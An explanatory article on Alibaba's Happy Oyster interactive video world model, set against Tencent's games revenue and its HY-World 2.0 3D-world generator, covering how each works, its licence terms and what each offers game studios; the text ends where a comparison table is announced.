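# Alibaba's Happy Oyster and Tencent's gaming and content market

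## Before April 2026: world models and the businesses of Alibaba and Tencent

Happy Oyster is an AI model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that generates video a user can steer while it runs. Alibaba announced it on 16 April 2026 for making films, video content and games. Games are the main business of Alibaba's rival Tencent, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba moves onto Tencent’s turf with AI model for 3D video* described the launch as part of an effort to challenge Tencent.

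### What a world model does

Happy Oyster is a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene will change in response to a user's actions and generates what the user sees next. Two more familiar kinds of software also show moving scenes, and the easiest way to see how the three differ is to compare what happens in each when a player presses "forward".

A text-to-video model turns a prompt into a finished clip, generating every frame before the viewer sees the first one. A viewer who would rather turn left at the end of a corridor has to write a new prompt and wait for a new clip.

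A game engine, such as Unity or Unreal, stores a game's objects and rules and draws each frame from them. Engines also give developers ready-made physics, rendering and sound (RocaNews, 2026, *Game Stocks Slide*). When the player presses "forward", the engine looks up the character's position, applies the rules (how fast the character walks, whether there is a wall in the way), records the new position and draws the view from there. Someone on the development team made the wall, and it will be in the same place tomorrow and for every other player.

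In a world model, nobody has built the corridor's walls. The model takes the images it has just shown and the "forward" command, and predicts the images that would plausibly come next, much as a language model predicts the next word of a sentence. The corridor moves past convincingly because the model has learned from a lot of video how corridors look to someone walking down them. The model need not store the walls or doors themselves, so whether a door is still there when the player turns round depends on how much of the earlier scene the model retains.

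Building a game on an engine takes long preparation, much of it spent on 3D assets, which are files that describe an object or place in three dimensions and that a developer can edit and load into the engine. A world model can start from a sentence or a picture, but it produces video, and a studio cannot extract a chair from a video and reuse it in Unity. Scores, inventories and match results also have to be exact, which is simple for software that stores them as numbers but much harder for software that predicts pictures.

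Journalists often use the term more loosely. Bloomberg describes world models as attempts to recreate real-world physics and spatial properties, says developers use them to train robots and self-driving cars, and counts both Google's Genie and Tencent's Hunyuan3D series among them. For a games studio, these are quite different products. Hunyuan3D generates 3D assets for use in a game engine, while Genie generates video that users can steer, which replaces part of what the engine does.

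### January 2026: Google's Genie and games companies' shares

Investors had encountered the idea that world models threaten games eleven weeks before Alibaba's announcement. On Thursday 29 January 2026, Google released Project Genie, a prototype that lets users make a world from text or an image and then move around in it. Only US subscribers to Google AI Ultra could use it. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* puts the price at US$125 a month.

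Games shares fell sharply the next day, 30 January. By the afternoon, according to Reuters' *Google's Project Genie Slams Shares of Video-Game Developers* (2026), Take-Two Interactive, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, had lost 10%, the online gaming platform Roblox over 12% and the engine maker Unity 21%. Insider Gaming's *Gaming Stocks Fall Drastically After Google Project Genie Announcement* lists a drop of 8.91% at the Polish studio CD Projekt Red. Take-Two had recovered slightly by the close, when it was down 7.93%, Roblox 13.17% and Unity 24.22%, according to Peters in *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*.

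The order of those falls makes sense, because Unity sells software that a world model might make unnecessary, whereas Take-Two owns a famous series whose value depends on more than its scenery. But one day's share prices are evidence of what shareholders feared, and only weak evidence of what Genie could do. Analysts and games executives disputed the threat over the following weeks, but Sherwood News found that investors kept selling.

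### How Tencent earns money from games

Tencent has the most to lose if the fear is right. Free Malaysia Today's *China tech giant Tencent logs 16% jump in annual net profit* (2026) calls it the world's largest video game publisher. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reports games revenue of RMB164.2 billion at home, up 18% on the year before, and RMB77.4 billion abroad, up 33%. The total of RMB241.6 billion (about US$34.5 billion at the year-end exchange rate) is just under a third of the group's revenue. Tencent does not give its percentage share of the Chinese games market, although in the same review of the year it claims to lead in long-form video and music streaming.

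A games company can earn this money by running games, by publishing them or by distributing them, and Tencent does all three.

Running a game means keeping it online, adding new material and selling players things such as characters, costumes or season passes. Much of Tencent's income comes from a few titles that have held their players for years, among them *Honour of Kings* and *Peacekeeper Elite*. Tencent calls a title "evergreen" if it brings in at least RMB4 billion in gross receipts a year and averages more than 5 million daily players on mobile or 2 million on PC. A new shooter, *Delta Force*, joined this group in 2025 and did much to lift domestic revenue. Games that Tencent develops itself are especially profitable. The company credits them for a rise in gross margin from 57% to 60% in the division that includes games and social networks, which produced more than half of the group's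 gross profit.

A game publisher releases and markets games, often ones made by another studio. It pays for a licence and shares the revenue with the developer. Tencent has a publishing business of this kind, and its accounts spread the cost of game licences over several years.

App stores and other platforms distribute games to players and keep part of what the players spend. Tencent both pays for distribution and provides it. It pays other companies' channels to carry its products and reports this cost together with bank fees. It also owns Weixin, known abroad as WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users across the two versions and contains Mini Games that people play without leaving the app. Advertisers pay Tencent to send users to those games. Tencent also reports some sales of virtual items in games under social networks, so the RMB241.6 billion figure excludes part of what it earns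 from players.

Tencent does not divide its games revenue among these activities, though a world model would affect them unequally. It would most directly affect the cost of making a game. It would not by itself attract players or persuade friends to leave a game they have long played together. Cheaper production could hurt Tencent if it let many small studios compete for players' time, but it could equally help Tencent by lowering costs at its own studios. The company reports that AI already speeds up the production of content for its games, and it ranks its own models among the industry's leaders in 3D and "World modeling". Cheng points out in *Tencent says AI will reshape games* that the effect on earnings was still unclear in March 2026.

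Tencent's film and video businesses are also relevant because Alibaba offered Happy Oyster to film-makers. Tencent runs the streaming service Tencent Video, the music service Tencent Music, and Video Accounts, the video feed inside Weixin. Users spent over 20% more time on Video Accounts in 2025 than in 2024.

A small Tencent division that produces and distributes films and television, licenses copyrights and sells merchandise had revenue of RMB8.1 billion and almost no gross profit. Tencent as a whole wrote off RMB30.3 billion of the cost of its video, music and other media content in 2025.

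### Alibaba's position

Alibaba earns most of its money from shopping. The figures below come from its *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) and cover October to December 2025. The profit column shows adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's preferred measure, which excludes interest, tax, amortisation and certain other items.

| Business | Revenue (RMB billion) | Change on a year earlier | Adjusted EBITA (RMB billion) |
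|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce in China | 159.3 | +6% | 34.6 |
| E-commerce abroad | 39.2 | +4% | −2.0 |
| Cloud | 43.3 | +36% | 3.9 |
| All others | 67.3 | −25% | −9.8 |
| Whole group, after internal sales and unallocated items | 284.8 | +2% | 23.4 |

Cloud computing, which includes AI services, was growing much faster than the other divisions, but from a smaller base and at a thin margin. In the same three months, Tencent's games brought in RMB59.3 billion, well above the revenue of Alibaba's cloud division. From April to December, Alibaba's revenue rose 3% to US$111.6 billion, while its net income fell 31% to US$11.2 billion (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

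Alibaba reports its games and film businesses under "All others" and publishes no separate revenue for either. The film and video business is the Hujing Digital Media and Entertainment Group, whose results improved in the quarter. The games business was Lingxi Games, a Guangzhou company that Alibaba built from acquisitions in 2014 and 2017. According to InvestGame, Lingxi has about 1,200 staff, five studios and two games platforms. Its main title is *Three Kingdoms Tactics*, a strategy game that has run since 2019 and has more than 100 million registered users.

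That is a real games company, but a small one beside Tencent. Naavik cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that players' monthly spending in *Three Kingdoms Tactics* peaked at US$50.9 million in May 2020. Tencent's games revenue in 2025 averaged almost US$2.9 billion a month. The first figure is player spending and the second is company revenue, but that difference could not account for a gap this large.

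In August 2026, Alibaba agreed to sell Lingxi to the private equity firm Trustar Capital. Osmonbekov's *Alibaba’s $2 billion gaming exit signals where Beijing wants its money* (2026) notes that the sale takes Alibaba out of in-house game development altogether. The internal memo announcing the sale gave neither a price nor a closing date. PocketGamer.biz's *Alibaba to sell Lingxi Games in $2bn deal* (2026) relays a Reuters figure of more than US$2 billion, while Caixin's *Alibaba to Sell Gaming Unit as It Sharpens AI Focus* (2026) cites Bloomberg's US$1.5 billion. The sale is hard to reconcile with the idea that Alibaba meant to compete with Tencent as a game maker, but selling tools to game makers fits what Alibaba was doing with AI.

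### Why Alibaba needed income from AI

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend RMB380 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Caixin's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025) reports that Tencent was putting AI into apps that people already used, while Alibaba concentrated on infrastructure and on charging other businesses to use its models. Alibaba's approach depends more on customers who pay for AI directly.

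Meanwhile, Alibaba reported that its net income fell 53% in the quarter to September 2025 and 66% in the quarter to December. AI spending was only part of the reason, as Alibaba was also spending heavily on quick commerce, the rapid delivery of meals and groceries. Quick-commerce revenue rose 56%, but the costs reduced the profit of the whole Chinese e-commerce division. Alibaba also spent RMB29 billion on capital expenditure in the December quarter.

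On 19 March 2026, the day of those results, Alibaba announced a target of more than US$100 billion in cloud and AI revenue. MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* records that the target counts only sales to outside customers and that Alibaba hopes to reach it "over the next five years". Bloomberg takes this to mean annual revenue, five times the present level. It could also mean a total over the five years, but that reading is less sensible, because Alibaba Cloud would bring in over US$70 billion in that time without any growth. Outside customers paid it more than RMB100 billion (about US$14 billion) in the eleven months to February.

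Multiplying annual revenue by five in five years takes growth of about 38% a year. Alibaba Cloud's sales to outside customers grew 35% in the December quarter, up from 29% the quarter before. The company therefore had to grow slightly faster than its best recent pace until 2031. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected the largest contribution to come from "model-as-a-service", in which customers pay to use AI models that run on Alibaba's computers.

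Customers usually pay for such models by the token, a small unit of the text or other data that a model reads or produces. *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (Hall, 2026) describes a price war in China in which leading Chinese models cost as little as a tenth or a twentieth as much as their US counterparts, and many were free to download. This helped Chinese companies win users abroad but raised doubts about whether they could profit.

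Alibaba had reorganised three days before it announced the target. On 16 March it formed Alibaba Token Hub, a business group under Wu's direct control, whose purpose Alibaba (2026) sums up as to "create, deliver, and apply tokens". The group brought together five units, whose work PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* describes:

- Tongyi Laboratory builds foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.
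- The model-as-a-service business builds the technical infrastructure for AI.
- The Qwen unit makes a personal assistant.
- The Wukong unit, which was new, makes a work platform for companies.
- The AI Innovation unit looks for new applications.

The reorganisation came after Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen language models, resigned earlier in March. He was the third senior Qwen executive to leave in 2026. Caixin (2026) reports that three members of his team also left, and that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell from HK$174.2 to around HK$134 during February and March. Wu needed to show investors that the group could turn research into products.

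The AI Innovation unit's first notable result was Happy Horse, a text-to-video model. It was listed anonymously when it reached the top of the rankings published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, in early April, and by 10 April Alibaba had identified itself as the owner. The model took first place for silent video and tied with Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, for video with sound, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). Only invited testers could use it at that point, but Alibaba planned to open it to developers soon.

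A Chinese competitor, Kuaishou, had already shown that AI video could sell. Its video service, Kling, was earning at a rate of US$240 million a year. Alibaba would need more than 400 businesses of that size to reach US$100 billion.

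## 16 April 2026: what Alibaba announced and who could use it

Alibaba announced Happy Oyster on Thursday 16 April 2026, days after identifying itself as the owner of Happy Horse. The same AI Innovation unit developed both models, according to Zhitong Finance's *Alibaba's ATH business group launches open-world model product HappyOyster* (2026). Happy Horse produces finished clips, while Happy Oyster lets users keep giving instructions as the video runs.

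### The uses Alibaba named

Alibaba described the product in an article on its own news site, and Alibaba Cloud republished the article. The company named three uses: real-time film making, interactive drama creation and game concept prototyping.

Real-time filmmaking means changing a shot as it unfolds. An interactive drama is a story that viewers can influence. Outlook Business' *What Is Alibaba’s Happy Oyster AI*, which draws on a blog post by Alibaba, adds quick storyboarding, which means sketching planned shots before filming. A game concept prototype is a rough version of an idea that a studio makes to find out whether the idea is worth fully funding.

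News reports widened this list. According to Bloomberg, the company said people could use the model to produce "films, video content and games". Alibaba had also posted about the launch on X, so it may have used the looser phrase itself. CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation* (2026) used more careful wording, describing technical support for film and television production and game development. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Unveils 3D World Model Happy Oyster* (2026) described Alibaba as "targeting" the production of game and film content, which refers to a market more than a capability.

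The broadest claim came from tbreak's *Alibaba's new AI can generate entire games and 3D worlds* (2026), which said Happy Oyster could generate complete video games and full-length films, citing Bloomberg. Bloomberg had written that the model could be used to develop games and produce films, without mentioning complete games or full-length films. Alibaba's announcement contains no claim about complete games, and its three-minute limit on continuous footage is hard to reconcile with full-length films.

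After a prototype persuades a studio to go ahead, the studio still has to build the game, usually with an engine and a team of artists and programmers. The case for seeing the launch as a move into Tencent's market is much stronger if Happy Oyster makes games than if it helps people plan them.

Several reports also described Happy Oyster as creating 3D environments. The scenes look three-dimensional and the user can move through them, but Alibaba calls the result generated footage and mentions no 3D files that a studio could download.

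### A session in Wandering mode

In Wandering mode, the user explores a scene generated from a text prompt, a picture or both. *HappyOyster*, a guide to the product by the Chinese blogger Lao Guo's Learning Space, gives the example of a photograph of the Meridian Gate of Beijing's Forbidden City with the words "morning, thin mist, guards patrolling". The model turns the photograph into a moving scene, and the user walks through the misty courtyard as the guards pass.

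The controls are the W, A, S and D keys, which many computer games use for walking. The user can view the courtyard either in first person, through the visitor's eyes, or in third person, with the camera following a visible character.

After a few steps the user passes the edge of the photograph, and the model has to invent what lies beyond. Alibaba says the world "keeps generating and remains coherent", and the blogger writes that there are no "air walls", the invisible barriers that stop players at the edge of a game's map. The invented part will look plausible without being accurate, which is harmless in a fantasy game but a problem for another use the blogger suggests, affordable first-person tours of historical places.

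Alibaba's promise of coherence is the harder one to keep. If the user walks for half a minute and turns round, the gate should still be there, with the same number of arches. Alibaba gave no figures for how often that happens. It renamed this mode Adventure in version 1.0, released on 17 June, according to 新智元's *阿里又放大招！一句话，造一个能走进去的世界* (2026).

### A session in Directing mode

Directing mode is for telling a story. If a user asks for two people arguing in a kitchen, the model starts to generate the scene, and the user can interrupt at any moment with text, speech or an image. The user might type that the camera should move closer to one of them, then say aloud that she should pick up her coat and leave. The next frames show her doing so. Alibaba says instructions can change the camera angle, direct characters or alter the plot, and that the mode can generate up to three minutes of continuous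 720p footage.

The user does not have to plan every event. Lao Guo's Learning Space describes an "event density" setting with three levels (calm, normal and dramatic), which the model uses to generate dialogue and changes of mood by itself. This would help someone looking for ideas more than a director whose script requires particular lines.

Research papers do not always use the names of the modes as Alibaba does. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, assigns keyboard navigation to Directing mode and describes Wandering as a mode in which the model explores by itself, which is nearly the reverse of Alibaba's account.

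### What Alibaba has explained about the mechanism

According to Alibaba's brief public explanation, Happy Oyster generates video as a stream, producing the next stretch while the user watches the current one. Four other features follow from the need to keep that stream steerable and stable.

Alibaba trained the model on long videos. A model can learn how water pours into a glass from a clip of a few seconds, but it needs a longer one to learn that the glass is still full when the camera returns to it. The company says this training lets the model capture "complex physical state transitions", but does not say where the videos came from.

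The model also accepts text, movement commands and images throughout generation. It has to combine each new instruction with what is already on the screen, so that a request for rain changes the weather but not the street.

The model reuses information from earlier frames, which Lao Guo's Learning Space calls persistent state reuse. According to the blogger, this stops objects from jumping and scenes from changing shape. The blogger's guide does not specify what information the model keeps or for how long.

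Finally, CnTechPost reports that the model generates sound together with the picture. The next few seconds of a scene depend on the user, so nobody can add footsteps afterwards, as a film-maker can with a finished clip.

Alibaba does not appear to have published a technical paper on Happy Oyster. As late as November 2026, *Zing-1.0* (2026) and *SceneMemBench* (2026), two research papers on interactive world models, still cited the April announcement as their source for it. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark from June, described the model as closed-source and tested it only by sending it commands and studying the video it produced. The announcement describes the model as "real time" but gives no frame rate or response time, and it does not state the model's size.

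### LingBot-World: how a published model does it

LingBot-World, a similar model with a published design, gives a better idea of the engineering. It comes from the Robbyant team at Ant Group, the payments company that grew out of Alibaba. The team released the model's code and described its methods in *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026). Happy Oyster may work differently, but it has to solve the same problems.

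The model estimates *p*(next frames | earlier frames, user's actions), the probability of each possible continuation given what the user has seen and the keys they are pressing. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the continuations in real recordings.

Robbyant started with Wan2.2, an open video model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Wan2.2 is a diffusion model, which begins with random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. It works on all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can fit both what comes before it and what comes after. This produces good clips, but users cannot steer a clip partway through, because all its frames are finished at the same time.

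To learn what the "forward" key does, a model needs video with a record of the keys someone pressed, which ordinary web video lacks. To train its world model, Robbyant therefore recorded people playing games and logged the exact time of each key press. Part of the training data also comes from scenes it rendered in Unreal Engine, a game engine that tracks the camera's position at every moment. In many of these scenes the camera loops back or turns around, so the video shows the same place twice and the model can learn that the place should not have changed.

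The team began training on five-second videos and gradually lengthened them to a minute. The model at this stage has two networks of about 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early, noisy steps and sets the layout of the scene, and the other handles the later steps and fills in detail.

Robbyant then added the controls. It encodes the keys as a row of on-off values and the camera's rotation as a geometric description, and combines the two. The combined signal scales and shifts the numbers inside the video model as it removes noise, which pushes the picture towards the view the action would produce. The team trained only the new layers in this step and froze the rest of the model, so that it would keep its ability to generate video while learning to follow commands.

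Speed required a larger change. Video models use attention, which compares each part of the video with the other parts to work out which of them matter to it. Robbyant divided the video into short chunks. Frames in a chunk can draw on each other and on earlier chunks, but not on later ones. This allows the model to generate one chunk, show it, read the user's next command and continue. Since earlier chunks no longer change, the computer can store and reuse their attention results, which saves a lot of computation. The state reuse in Happy Oyster is probably similar, though Alibaba has not published enough to confirm it.

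The team also trained a faster model to imitate the slow one in only a few noise-removal steps, which is called distillation. Unlike the slow model, the fast one produces a picture that gradually drifts, because it continues from frames it generated itself and a small mistake in one chunk carries into the next. Robbyant trained the model on its own output so that it learned to recover from its errors. The distilled videos still often looked worse than the original model's, so the team used another network, which learns to tell generated video from real video, to improve their quality.

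The finished system produces 16 frames a second and responds in under one second. Cinema films run at 24 frames a second, while many action games run at 60 and respond so quickly that players hardly notice the delay. A delay of nearly a second is tolerable when walking through a courtyard but far too long for dodging a punch.

*WorldRoamBench* ranked LingBot-World third among the models it tested for following commands in first person, but only tenth for memory. A demonstration in which the camera turns smoothly at the press of a key is therefore little evidence that the room will be the same when the player turns back. This applies equally to Alibaba's demonstrations.

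### Who could use it, and on what terms

To try Happy Oyster, people had to apply through its website, happyoyster.cn, and join a waiting list. Bloomberg described this stage as limited early access, CnTechPost as a closed beta and Zhitong Finance as "internal testing". The last phrase is probably a literal translation of *neice*, a Chinese term that software companies also use for tests with invited outsiders. Alibaba did not publish the number of places or the criteria for admission, and it reserved the right to refuse an account without giving a reason.

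Launch coverage gave no price or commercial release date, and tbreak noted that API details were also missing. Happy Horse was further along, with developers due to get API access on 30 April, according to media reports cited by Zhitong Finance. A test of Happy Oyster for businesses and developers began only on 19 July, according to IT之家's *阿里“快乐生蚝”上线，一句话生成可玩世界* (2026).

Alibaba had at least prepared to charge for Happy Oyster. The product's *Terms of Service* provide for paid memberships with monthly credits that expire after a month, but they list no prices. They also mention tipping and rewards programmes, which have no obvious place in a world model. Part of the document may therefore be a template, so the payment clauses are weak evidence of a specific plan.

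The terms matter a good deal to a studio. A user's contract is with Sleepless Horizon Technology Private Limited, under Singapore law. Users own what they generate, as far as the law allows, and the terms contain no ban on commercial use. A small studio could therefore put Happy Oyster footage in a film and sell the film. Four other provisions make that ownership less valuable than it sounds:

- The user grants the company and its affiliates a permanent, worldwide, free licence to adapt, publish and distribute both the material uploaded and the video generated, and to pass those rights on to others.
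- Another user may receive similar or identical output, and the first user has no claim to it.
- The company does not promise that the output is free of other people's copyright. Users must cover its losses if their use leads to a claim, while its own liability stops at US$100 or six months of the user's fees, whichever is greater.
- Users may not employ the output to develop products that compete with Happy Oyster or resemble it in function.

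Confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle to the use Alibaba proposed, because a studio prototyping a game usually hasn't announced it yet. Happy Oyster's terms require users to confirm that their uploads are neither confidential nor proprietary, and treat everything they upload or generate as non-confidential unless they have a separate contract. Concept art for an unreleased game is normally both confidential and proprietary, so the standard terms, taken literally, exclude it. A studio would have to negotiate its own agreement or test the model with material it did not mind losing control of.

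The company may also train its models on uploads and output that are not personal data. Happy Oyster's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect the day before the launch, refers to "de-identified" user content for this purpose. Removing a designer's name from a drawing protects the designer's privacy but does not keep the drawing secret. The policy lists Singapore as the storage location for personal data.

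### What the April limits ruled out

The announcement gives only the three-minute, 720p figure, which applies to Directing mode. Outlook Business reports separate limits for each mode and attributes them to Alibaba.

| | Wandering mode | Directing mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the user controls | Movement and viewpoint | Camera, characters and plot |
| Longest video | One minute | Three minutes |
| Resolution | 480p | 480p or 720p |

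Lao Guo's Learning Space gives slightly longer durations, "over one minute" and "more than 3 minutes", but the same 720p ceiling, which it describes as too low for high-definition commercial work. A 720p picture has about 0.9 million pixels, less than half as many as full high definition and one-ninth as many as 4K. Software can enlarge the picture, but the added detail is estimated.

Length is the other difficulty for film. A 90-minute feature would need at least thirty Directing sessions, and each actor's face would have to stay the same across all of them. A user could perhaps start each session with an image from the previous one, but that image wouldn't show the part of the room behind the camera. The terms of use also forbid "visually shocking or disturbing content", which would exclude much horror and some war films. Storyboards, tests of camera movement and short pieces for phone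 screens fit within all these limits and suit the pace of work that Alibaba had in mind.

In April, film-makers with early access could try out an interactive drama, but they could not release one to the public. A drama stays interactive only while the model is generating it, so each viewer needs access to the model. A film-maker could record a session and publish it, but the audience would see an ordinary video. The model had no API, so film-makers could not build an app around it, and the terms prohibited sharing an account.

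For games, the separation of the two modes was a more serious restriction than the picture quality. Lao Guo's Learning Space reports that users could not switch smoothly between exploring and directing. In Wandering mode, a user could walk up to a castle gate but could not use Directing mode to make the guards attack. In Directing mode, the user could order the attack, but only from outside the scene, with no way to run from the guards. Most games require the player to move through a place and cause events in it at the same time. Alibaba's April version, which limited the more game-like mode to one minute, offered these as two separate products on one website.

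A minute at 480p is still enough to show colleagues what walking through a flooded city or a paper-cut forest might feel like. It is too short to test whether a level is fun, a puzzle is fair or a fight is too hard, since those tests require rules that stay the same between attempts. Of the three uses Alibaba named, game concept prototyping was realistic in April 2026 as long as the concept was a setting or a mood. To test how a game would play, a studio still had to build a prototype with other tools.

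## 16 April 2026: Tencent's HY-World 2.0 and what each product gives a game maker

On the day Alibaba announced Happy Oyster, Tencent released HY-World 2.0, an open-source model for generating 3D worlds. Both companies call their product a world model and offer it to game makers. But HY-World 2.0 produces 3D assets for a game engine, while Happy Oyster streams video.

HY-World belongs to Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models. According to KrASIA's *Tencent's HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds*, Tencent announced version 1.0, which generated simple 3D scenes, in July 2025, and version 1.5 added real-time interaction that December.

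### What Tencent released in April

HY-World 2.0 can reconstruct a real place in 3D from several photographs or a video, and generate an imaginary place from a sentence or a single picture. On 16 April Tencent published a technical report and the code for reconstruction. The download page, Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026), marked all the parts needed for generation as "Coming Soon". Two days later, the installer *HY-World 2.0 for Pinokio* (IAnMove, 2026) still offered only reconstruction because those parts were unavailable.

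Tencent published the first part of the generation software on 11 May and the rest on 18 May. Until then, a studio that wanted to generate a village had to use Tencent's website, where people could apply for access, according to Zhitong Finance's *Tencent releases and open-sources the Hunyuan 3D World Model 2.0* (2026). So in April, access to the most useful part of HY-World 2.0 was similar to access to Happy Oyster.

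### How a sentence becomes a 3D village

Tencent's technical report, *HY-World 2.0* (2026), divides generation into four stages. Suppose the prompt asks for a medieval village square.

The first model, HY-Pano 2.0, generates a panorama, a single picture of the view in every direction from the middle of the square. The team trained it on real panoramas and scenes rendered in Unreal Engine. The left and right edges of the picture meet behind the viewer, so the software blends them to hide the seam.

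A panorama looks right from only one spot. If the viewer steps sideways, the back of the village well should come into view, but the panorama doesn't show it. The second stage, WorldNav, plans where a camera should go to fill such gaps. It estimates the distance to each visible surface, which turns the flat picture into a cloud of 3D points, and works out where a person could walk. Qwen3-VL, an image-reading model from Alibaba, identifies landmarks and obstacles. WorldNav then plans up to 35 camera paths that avoid collisions. Some circle the landmarks, some lead to the farthest points a walker could reach, and others are meant to capture surfaces the panorama missed.

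In the third stage, WorldStereo 2.0 generates what the camera would see along each path. Tencent adapted this video model to produce a few widely spaced frames, because neighbouring frames of ordinary video are nearly identical and add little. Frames from two paths past the same house could easily show two different houses. To prevent this, the model uses the point cloud for the rough position of everything and earlier frames of the same spot for the detail.

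The last stage combines the frames into one scene. WorldMirror 2.0, which also does the reconstruction from photographs, estimates the depth of each frame, and the software lines up the results. It then fits a large number of Gaussian splats to the pictures. A splat is a coloured, translucent blob with a position, size, orientation and opacity. To find the colour of a pixel, the computer works through the blobs in that direction from front to back:

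pixel colour = Σ *c*ₖ*σ*ₖ*T*ₖ, where *T*₁ = 1 and *T*ₖ₊₁ = *T*ₖ(1 − *σ*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the colour of blob number *k*, *σ*ₖ is its opacity, and *T*ₖ is the share of light that the blobs in front of it let through. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and leaves 40% for the blobs behind. Training adjusts the blobs until the drawn pictures match the generated ones, and removes blobs that contribute almost nothing. Across ten test scenes, Tencent reduced the average number of blobs from 6 million to 1.38 million with little loss of quality.

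Splats have no solid surface, so a character would fall through them. The software therefore also derives a mesh, a surface of connected triangles, from the finished scene.

The whole process took 712 seconds, just under 12 minutes, on Nvidia H20 data-centre chips. Like Happy Oyster, HY-World 2.0 contains a generative video model, but Tencent's model finishes running before play starts, and ordinary graphics software can then draw the village.

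### What a studio can load into an engine

The model outputs splats, meshes and point clouds. Tencent says Unity, Unreal Engine, the robot simulator Isaac Sim and the 3D modelling program Blender can import them. Its overview leaves the exact file formats to separate documentation.

Game engines already draw triangles, so a developer can import the mesh like any other model and switch on collisions. Splats usually need a plug-in. A sensible arrangement is to show the splats, which look better, and use an invisible mesh to stop characters walking through walls. Tencent's viewer works this way, and the technical report shows characters climbing stairs in it.

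Tencent calls the results "fully editable", which is true only in a limited sense. Each splat has a fixed colour that includes the scene's lighting, so a studio that wants the same village at night has a good deal of work to do. The mesh is a coarse surface covering everything, and the last stage has no step that separates a door from its wall. HY-World 1.0 could separate objects such as cars, trees and furniture, according to The Decoder's *Tencent releases Hunyuan World Model 1.0 Lite*. With version 2.0, an artist can cut up or replace parts of the scene, but would have to find the boundaries between objects.

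Hardware is another obstacle for a small studio. The main panorama model has about 80 billion parameters, which take up some 160 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Tencent also offers a much smaller model for this stage, but WorldStereo 2.0 has another 17 billion parameters. A consumer graphics card can display the finished world, so only generating it requires more powerful hardware.

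### What Tencent's tests measured

Tencent tested the components separately, mostly against other research models. HY-Pano 2.0 came first on all five quality measures when starting from a picture and on three of the five when starting from text.

WorldStereo 2.0 has to show what a camera would see from a particular position, and errors in that view distort the final scene. On 100 test images, its rotation error was 0.492, compared with 0.762 for its predecessor and 3.481 for WorldPlay, part of Tencent's HY-World 1.5.

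Another test measured how accurately the model reproduced the shape of a real place. The model received one picture of the place and generated the rest, and the team compared the resulting points with a reconstruction from many photographs. Precision (*P*) is the share of generated points that lie close to points in the reconstruction, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reconstruction's points that the generated ones cover. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high.

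On a set of scenes called MipNeRF360, WorldStereo 2.0 had a precision of 43.19%, a recall of 65.32% and an F1 score of 51.27, compared with 42.60 for the best competitor, FlashWorld. The low precision means that more than half of the points Tencent's model generated were too far from a real surface to count. That would be a serious fault in a survey of a real building, but it matters much less in an invented village, where the back of a house only has to be plausible.

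Tencent's model also came first on a second set, Tanks and Temples, but some of the figures cannot be right. The faster version of WorldStereo 2.0 has an F1 score of 43.16, with a precision of 40.41 and a recall of 44.41. F1 cannot exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, which is 42.41 here. The F1 score for SEVA, a competitor, has the same error.

None of these tests included Happy Oyster, and none measured whether a generated scene works as a game level.

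### What the licence allows

The Machine Herald's *Tencent Open-Sources HY-World 2.0* (2026), an article written by an AI system, describes the licence as a custom one that Tencent wrote for this model. A studio therefore can't tell from the word "open-source" what it may do with the model or where. Apart from the licence itself, the best guide is how Tencent licensed its earlier 3D models.

The licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0, which Tencent (2025) released in January 2025, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere Tencent charges no royalties but sets extra commercial terms for companies with more than 1 million monthly users. The same territorial exclusions apply to Hunyuan3D 2.1 and to HunyuanWorld-Voyager, an earlier world model that users discussed in the forum thread *Available to the world except the European Union*.

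If HY-World 2.0 follows this pattern, a small studio in Texas could use it for free, a studio in Warsaw or Seoul could not use it, and a large publisher would need an agreement with Tencent, which is probably a competitor. A studio should check the territory clause before building a level on the model's output.

A studio that downloads HY-World 2.0 and runs it on its own computers does not have to send its concept art to anyone, so it avoids the confidentiality problem in Happy Oyster's standard terms.

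### Why the difference between video and 3D assets matters commercially

If 10,000 people each spent an hour in a village, Happy Oyster would have to generate 10,000 hours of video, and the computing would cost the game's owner money for as long as people played. HY-World 2.0 would generate the village once, in about 12 minutes, and the players' own machines would draw it from then on. A studio could therefore sell that game for a single payment, as studios usually do.

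Tencent makes this argument in a table that compares 3D worlds with video world models. It lists the cost of drawing a finished world as roughly zero, claims unlimited playing time and "zero-error control" for HY-World 2.0, and says video models have no 3D consistency. Tencent is promoting its own product, and the table leaves out what video does better. The splat village is a still scene, and a developer has to add any rising smoke or walking villagers. In Happy Oyster the guards are already moving, and in Directing mode a user can ask for rain. A director can get a shot of the village in the rain at once, whereas HY-World 2.0 would provide a set that still needs animation, weather and a camera.

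Alibaba had announced no 3D export for Happy Oyster, but a studio could try to get a 3D scene with Tencent's WorldMirror 2.0, which can reconstruct scenes from video. The studio would record a walk through a Happy Oyster village and give the video to WorldMirror. The result would depend on how consistent the village stayed during the walk. If a house changed shape between two frames, the frames would give WorldMirror conflicting positions for the walls.

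### One village, two products

Suppose a studio wants to make a two-player game with a village to walk through, a locked door and a score. The table shows what each product would have contributed in April 2026.

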